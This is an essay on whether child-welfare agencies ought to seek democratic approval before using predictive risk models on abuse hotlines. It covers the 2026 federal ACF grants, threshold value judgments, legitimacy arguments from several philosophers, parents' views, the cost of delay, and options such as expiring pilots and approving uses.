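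Boston had consulted parents about the principles, just as Ofqual had asked the public about the principle of adjusting England's 2020 grades but not about the formula. Most people can agree that teenagers need sleep, but they may object when they learn what time their own six-year-old will have to get up. The protest worked because every parent could look up one school on a list and understand the result. To get equally useful comments on a hotline model, a county would have to publish something like a dozen invented families with the score each would receive. Parents could then object if, for example, a mother's treatment for depression had added three points.

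Impact assessments rely on officials to spot problems with an automated system. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels, with more safeguards at the higher ones, and publish the result. Child protection in Canada is mostly a provincial matter, so the requirement rarely covers it. Under the GDPR, a public body planning high-risk use of personal data must assess the effects, but it needs to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate" and does not have to publish its assessment. New York repealed the part of its LOADinG Act that would have required assessments. An honest assessment can make an agency change its plans, and critics can quote a published one, but under all of these laws the agency assesses its own system.

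### The federal grants of 2026

The US government is now paying agencies to adopt predictive models and asking them to involve families in the process. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the federal health department, published its brief in favour of the models on March 5, 2026, after a roundtable in December 2025, according to ACF's page for the brief. A later press release, ACF's *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), puts both events a year earlier, apparently by mistake. The brief's key points cover accuracy, saved time and possible uses, but not who should approve a model.

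The May 28 press release presented the grants as part of an executive order by President Trump that directs ACF to expand states' use of such technology. Agencies had until July 13 to apply. ACF received 21 applications and chose ten recipients: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop reported that each would receive roughly $600,000 for a three-year project. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork.

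The Administration for Children and Families did not have to take public comments on the programme, because the federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants from its comment requirement. The health department had voluntarily applied that requirement to grants since 1971, but ended the policy in March 2025.

In its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families expects grant recipients to engage "families and community stakeholders in design and oversight", evaluate whether their risk thresholds suit the jurisdiction, and allow "clinical overrides", meaning that staff can depart from a score. Involving families in design goes further than asking them to comment on a finished model, and a state could use it to let parents discuss the threshold before setting it.

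A less conscientious state could satisfy the wording with a few meetings. The project requirements don't include a comment period or a vote, and they don't require the agency to publish the model or explain why it rejected families' suggestions. In the instructions for describing the work, the requirement to "demonstrate your focus on transparency and community engagement" appears under the heading about training and sharing lessons with other agencies. In the part about designing and testing the model, applicants must describe its scope, its intended use and the agency's readiness, but not the role families will play. Applicants had less than seven weeks between the announcement and the deadline, so many probably chose what to build before asking many parents.

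The grants are also only part of the federal money. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that any state can already be reimbursed for half of certain costs of predictive models, with no overall limit on the funding. The ten grants require recipients to engage families in design and oversight, but a state that used only the reimbursement would not have that duty.

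## Is democratic approval owed even where the law does not require it?

Many American counties could lawfully add a risk model to their child abuse hotline without a vote or a public comment period. Whether they ought to ask for approval first is a moral question. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Choosing what a system predicts, and how high a score must be before officials act on it, involves value judgments.
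2. When the state backs a value judgment with coercion, it needs the approval of the people subject to it or of their representatives.
3. General statutes and officials' ordinary mandates do not supply that approval.
4. A right to appeal later cannot replace it.

If all four are true, an agency must get specific approval for a system before using it.

### The value judgment in a threshold

Suppose a hotline is deciding whether to investigate a family whose child has a probability p of coming to serious harm. Let f be the harm done by a needless investigation and m the harm of missing a child in danger, and assume that an investigation always protects such a child. Investigating does more good than harm if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, which means p is greater than f ÷ (f + m). A county that sets its threshold for investigating at a 10 percent risk is acting as if missing a child were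 nine times as bad as a needless investigation. If it lowers the threshold to 5 percent, the ratio rises to 19.

Some investigations fail to protect the child. If half fail, a county that puts the ratio at nine should investigate only when the risk reaches about 18 percent. Researchers could estimate the failure rate from data, but not the right ratio. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, discuss a similar choice in predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They expect reasonable people to disagree about how to balance the two kinds of error, partly because people weigh the effects of prison on jobs, health and families differently.

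Automated tools do involve value judgments, but so do much older methods. Somebody chose the points and cut-offs on the paper questionnaires that most American agencies still use, and legislatures rarely vote on them. A screener who uses no tool also applies a threshold, which is unwritten and may change from day to day. If value judgments alone required a vote, the county would also need one on its questionnaire and its training manual.

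Stone and Mittelstadt avoid this result by asking whether a system creates a new power. An agency does not need fresh approval to keep using a legitimate power it already has, unless automation changes who holds the power or what kind of power it is. On this test, a county could put its old questionnaire on a tablet without a vote. It would need a vote to use a model that searches the jail and hospital records of everyone in a household, because no screener could do that during a phone call. It would also need a vote to use a vendor's model if the vendor had chosen what to predict.

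In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI creates such a need. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe his reasoning, agencies either use AI in systems that are already coercive or use it without making coercion more widespread. Allegheny County fits that description fairly well, since the share of scored reports it investigated rose by only about 2 percentage points. But the tool also changed which families the county investigated, and a family investigated only because of the tool would not be reassured by the small overall increase. Stone and Mittelstadt's test takes account of this, but it is vague, because almost any new database changes an agency's power a little.

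### Good results and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy and fairness are standards for how someone should use power, and do not establish who should have it. In their analogy, you may be a much better investor than your friend, and care about your friend's welfare, but this does not entitle you to manage your friend's money. On this view, a county needs further justification for using a model, even if the model finds children in danger more reliably than its staff do.

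The analogy fits child protection imperfectly, because the friend is risking only their own money, while a parent who beats a child is harming someone else. A neighbour who hears the beating may break down the door without waiting for a vote. But the neighbour could not use that emergency to justify keeping files on every family in the street and regularly visiting the ones with the highest scores.

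Consent could in theory justify a power like that, but it has to be informed and voluntary, and a family cannot opt out of a hotline. Even a signed form may be weak evidence of such consent. For *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025), Ashleigh Washington interviewed 13 Black parents in New York City. One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, went to a police station to report that her baby's father had assaulted her. The officer reported her to the child abuse hotline, and caseworkers came to her home that night. Kassy later signed a release for her son's medical records without looking at it closely, because "I just wanted them out of my face". Health information that caseworkers collect with such forms can feed into the city's risk scores.

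Another possible justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that the essentials of a constitution should rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. Such reasons might establish that every child deserves protection, but they can't determine whether the ratio should be nine or 19. For questions like this, Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising approach, since it at least gives citizens equal influence in principle. They accept that differences in wealth and education make influence unequal in practice, so a vote confers legitimacy only to a degree.

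The second premise refers only to coercion. A caseworker visiting a home or an official reclaiming a benefit is clearly coercive, but an exam grade is not, at least in the ordinary sense. Stone and Mittelstadt define power more broadly, as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. That definition would cover England's 2020 exam grades, but it would also cover a head teacher setting a timetable. The premise is more plausible if it applies to serious effects on people's lives, whether or not officials use coercion.

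Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that institutions should let affected people speak and should show that they are willing to consider those people's needs, even if the results are no better. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change the result, although 80 percent of the groups left it unchanged. Dividing goods is very different from being a mother under investigation, and the experiment measured only whether participants felt the process was fair. An agency could hold meetings that make a bad system feel fair without improving it. Wielinga and Buijsman's argument is also more direct support for listening to affected families than for holding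 a county council vote.

### What the legislature delegated

Officials can reply to the third premise that voters elected the legislature, the legislature told the agency to protect children, and the agency chose its tools. Voters who dislike the tools can elect other legislators.

Himmelreich similarly argues that democratising AI would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that broad participation uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral problems of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted calls for it. The objection about resources could apply in Maya's county, where her mother works nights and would struggle to attend an evening workshop on risk models, while a retired resident could attend every one.

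However, Himmelreich's objections are to direct participation by more people in more decisions. He wants the administration itself to become more democratic, and a county could accept all his objections and still ask its elected council to vote on a model. Stone and Mittelstadt also favour using existing legislatures and regulators. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but accepts that doing so may have drawbacks.

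The usual justification for legislatures delegating power to agencies is that agencies have expertise and can adapt as conditions change. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency gives up both advantages when it relies on software that its officials can't explain or adjust. In *Ledgerwood*, for example, the care-hours algorithm reduced an amputee's help at home because he had no "foot problems". Agency officials and the software's suppliers blamed each other.

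Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise, like accuracy, does not create officials' power and is only a standard for how they use it. Calo and Citron's argument works even if that is true. If a legislature delegated a decision because it expected experts to make it, an agency that leaves the decision to software nobody at the agency understands is doing something the legislature did not agree to. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves accept that people can lose legitimacy by breaking the conditions attached to their power.

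On this view, whether a general statute is enough depends on the agency. Allegheny County commissioned its own tool, published evaluations and changed what the tool predicts when it found a problem, so it can claim to be using the expertise the legislature relied on. A county that turns on a vendor's risk score after a software update has a much weaker claim. Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits, which tend to involve the worst systems. They do not want agencies to abandon automation, and they think underfunding has driven many agencies to it. They advise agencies to adopt a tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify delegation.

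Coglianese suggests that algorithms may carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully than people do, although he worries that government will become less empathic. A developer has to specify exactly what a model should predict, while 40 screeners may each have a slightly different aim. But a developer can build a model to follow a legislature's wishes only if the legislature has expressed them. A statute that requires an agency to "receive and assess reports" gives a developer no guidance on whether to predict injuries or removals from home.

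Voters also need to know that a system exists before they can hold anyone responsible for it. In a paper described in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a state must treat people as equals and also let them see that it does. If an official investigates a father because a neighbour reported bruises, the father can ask whether a richer man would have had the same visit. If the official investigates because families with similar records have often lost their children, the father has no way to judge this.

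Only two of the 13 parents whom Washington interviewed knew about New York's algorithms. The city can't treat voters' silence as approval when they have never heard of a model. Allegheny County held public meetings before it introduced its tool, so the fact that voters haven't used elections to oppose it is at least some evidence that they accept it.

### Corrections that come too late

The fourth premise is right about most appeals. A father can appeal to have a false entry removed from his record, but the tribunal has no reason to ask whether the model should predict something else. Courts sometimes correct the underlying rule. The Dutch courts did so in the childcare benefits affair, but only after families had suffered for years.

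Political pressure can be quicker. The British government stopped relying on the 2020 grading model four days after pupils got their A-level results. But those pupils could see their grades and compare them with what they had expected. A family can't protest about a score it has never heard of. Some harm also can't be corrected later as a grade can, such as what happened on the night ACS caseworkers told Kassy to wake her baby and undress him.

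The four premises therefore support democratic approval for some systems but not others. An agency should get approval before using a system that gives officials a new power over families and has serious effects that are hard to reverse. This includes a hotline model that draws on medical and criminal records, but not a program that measures the walking distance to school, even though its programmers also had to make choices.

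### Voters who will never be investigated

Even when an elected body approves a system, the people it affects most may have had little influence on the vote. Children have none, and it is hard to say who represents them. Maya's mother can vote but would probably prefer no investigation, while most other voters will never meet Maya.

Parents who are likely to face an investigation can vote, but they are usually a minority. Washington cites research showing that child welfare workers investigate nearly half of Black children in New York City before they turn 18, and that Black children are six times as likely as white children to face an investigation. Suppose that 6,000 of a county's 100,000 voters realistically might be investigated. The other 94,000 would suffer almost none of the harm from false positives, and might feel safer knowing that the county was looking for abusive parents. They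 could easily support a much lower threshold than they would accept for themselves. The political power that Justice Holmes relied on in *Bi-Metallic* could protect landowners when every property's valuation rose together, but it offers much less protection to 6,000 voters when the other 94,000 are content with the threshold.

This is a conjecture about how people would vote, and some evidence is against it. Critics helped to stop the Danish government's plan for models like Gladsaxe's, and an elected minister in New Zealand vetoed the study of newborn babies. But both plans would have scored families whom nobody had reported. Most parents could imagine missing a dentist's appointment and being scored for it in Gladsaxe. A hotline model scores only families that someone has reported, and many voters may assume that nobody will ever report them.

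Children in danger are also a minority, and a majority of voters might refuse to pay for investigations that would protect them. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democratic authorisation does not guarantee just results. Even after a vote, families would still need anti-discrimination law and due process, and children in danger would need an agency with a duty to protect them.

Children's right to be heard under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child does not include a vote. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention issued General Comment 25, on children's rights in the digital environment. General comments interpret the convention and do not themselves bind states. According to *Northern Ireland's AI Strategy Response* (2026), a submission by the legal charity Children's Law Centre, the comment treats AI as part of the digital environment and requires states to regulate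 it to protect children from harm, discrimination and violations of privacy. The comment also stresses the importance of involving children in developing legislation, policies and services, but it does not make a system's use conditional on their agreement.

Northern Ireland's draft AI strategy shows how easily governments can overlook children. The Children's Law Centre complains that the draft did not mention them at all. It also objects to the strategy's claim that AI is here and people must embrace it, because this leaves little room to ask whether a particular use is desirable. Children consulted on that basis can only suggest how to use a system. A seven-year-old could contribute little to a discussion of hotline thresholds, but teenagers who have been through an investigation could tell an agency, for example, whether it was worse to be questioned at home or at school.

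### What affected families and caseworkers want

Most research on affected people's views of these models uses workshops and interviews, which are good for finding out what people object to, but not how many share an objection. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues reported on workshops with families, child welfare staff and service providers. The researchers found that discomfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the existing child welfare system, and proposed more transparency and better communication. The team included two of the Allegheny tool's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan.

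In workshops described in a 2022 paper, Logan Stapleton and colleagues also asked whether agencies should use such models at all. Participants worried that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested other ways to use data to support families, and alternatives that needed little or no technology.

Moon and colleagues summarise workshop research in which people consistently objected that the models focus on a family's problems and leave out its strengths. For example, a score based on old reports does not fall because Maya's grandmother collects her on Thursdays. Moon and colleagues also describe studies in which caseworkers overrode bad recommendations or changed what they entered to get a different result. Caseworkers in homelessness services were more interested in tools that would help them use their case notes.

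Parents may object to the system behind the model more than to the model. Kassy told Washington that if families had received the resources they needed, ACS might not "need that technology". Raising the threshold would not address her objection. Washington's 13 interviews can't represent all New York parents, and they do not include any child whose report the hotline wrongly dismissed. But in both the interviews and the workshops, people wanted a say in what the system is for. An agency has usually decided that by the time it shows them a finished model, so it would have to ask them before it hired a developer.

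### The cost of delay

Delay can also harm children. FREOPP, an American think tank that supports predictive models, says that Allegheny's tool has been "associated with" a 23 percent reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. This is weak evidence that the tool saved lives, because such cases are rare and their number varies by chance. A county with 20 one year could easily have 15 the next without changing anything. The 21 percent reduction in hospital admissions for injuries in the Colorado trial is more persuasive.

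Suppose that this result is right, and that hospitals admit 100 of a county's reported children for injuries each year. The tool would prevent 21 of those admissions. If the council took six months to approve it, 10 or 11 children would go to hospital with injuries that the county could have prevented. Nobody would know which children the tool would have protected, so they could not sue or tell their stories to a reporter, as a wrongly investigated family can. Calo and Citron criticize automation, but they acknowledge a similar problem, which is that a government could build a perfect system for a lucky few while other people wait longer for justice and so are denied it.

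The calculation changes if the tool might do harm. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it would cause 21 extra admissions a year, perhaps because screeners trusted low scores too much, and that nobody would notice for five years. If the approval process would stop half of such tools, it would prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 21 × 5, or 10.5, admissions. There is an 80 percent chance that the tool is good, so the delay would allow an average of 0.8 × 10.5, or 8.4, admissions that the tool would have prevented. On these invented numbers, approval would slightly reduce admissions overall. But if the county monitored the tool well enough to notice the harm within a year, approval would prevent only about two admissions, fewer than the delay would allow.

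So on safety grounds alone, good monitoring can matter more than prior approval. But the calculation leaves out needless investigations and people's right to a say over the power officials hold over them. It also leaves out the possibility that a council would reject a tool that works, in which case the loss would last as long as the ban.

Approval does not have to delay a tool by six months. Allegheny County took about two years to get from inviting proposals to using its tool, so elected officials could have debated its purpose and data during that time without delaying it. Agencies can also exaggerate the urgency, as the trial judge in *Ledgerwood* said Arkansas's had. Researchers could learn that the Colorado tool prevented injuries only by comparing families with and without a score. The case for speed is strongest after a trial like that has succeeded, when a council also has good evidence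 on which to vote.

### Approving uses, pilots and high-stakes systems

Several compromises would let elected representatives decide the most important questions without voting on every version of a model.

| Approach | How a county might apply it to a hotline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval scaled to the stakes | The council votes on any score that can lead to an investigation, but the director can approve a tool that sorts paperwork | The agency may describe a serious system as a minor one |
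| A pilot with an expiry date | Screeners see scores for half of the reports, and permission lapses after three years unless the council renews it | There may be too few cases to show an effect, or renewal may become a formality |
| Approval of a use | The council permits risk scores for screening, lists the records they may draw on and limits how many families the model may flag | The council may not foresee the effects of choices that developers make within those limits |

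Scaling approval to the stakes keeps the council out of trivial decisions, but somebody has to classify each system. If ACS did it, the agency would presumably put its own models in a low category. The council could instead define the high category itself, for instance as any score that affects which families get a visit or closer scrutiny. That definition would cover ACS's severe-harm model however the agency classified it.

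Stone and Mittelstadt favour something like the approval of uses. They compare it to insurance, where legislators and regulators decide who may sell policies and forbid discrimination, but leave companies to set individual premiums. A council could likewise control a model's effects without understanding its formula. In the invented county with 10,000 reports a year, the original threshold flagged 2,250 children. If the council capped flags at 15 percent of reports, the county would need a stricter threshold. Councillors could debate whether 1,500 families was too many even if they could not follow a debate about statistical weights.

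A pilot has to last long enough for the county to learn whether the scores help. With 100 hospital admissions a year and half of the families in each group, the county would expect 50 admissions a year among families without a score and about 40 among families with one. A gap of 10 could easily arise by chance. After three years the expected gap would be about 31, roughly twice the normal chance variation and around the level where researchers begin to take a result seriously. Half the families would go without scores during that time, but nobody would know which half was better off until the results came in.

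A county could combine these methods. Its council could permit hotline scores for a three-year trial, limit the data used and the number of families flagged, and let staff adjust the model within those limits. Parents who had been through investigations could help draft the conditions and examine the results before any renewal. This would be easier than passing a separate statute for each model, although the history of the LOADinG Act suggests that even a general authorisation requirement can be hard to pass.

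An expiry date means that the county must stop using the model if the council does nothing. This protects families from a bad model that everyone has forgotten about. But if the trial had shown fewer injuries, children would be hurt because the council had run out of time to vote. The original permission could allow for this by letting the county continue for six more months if an independent evaluator reported that the model was preventing injuries.
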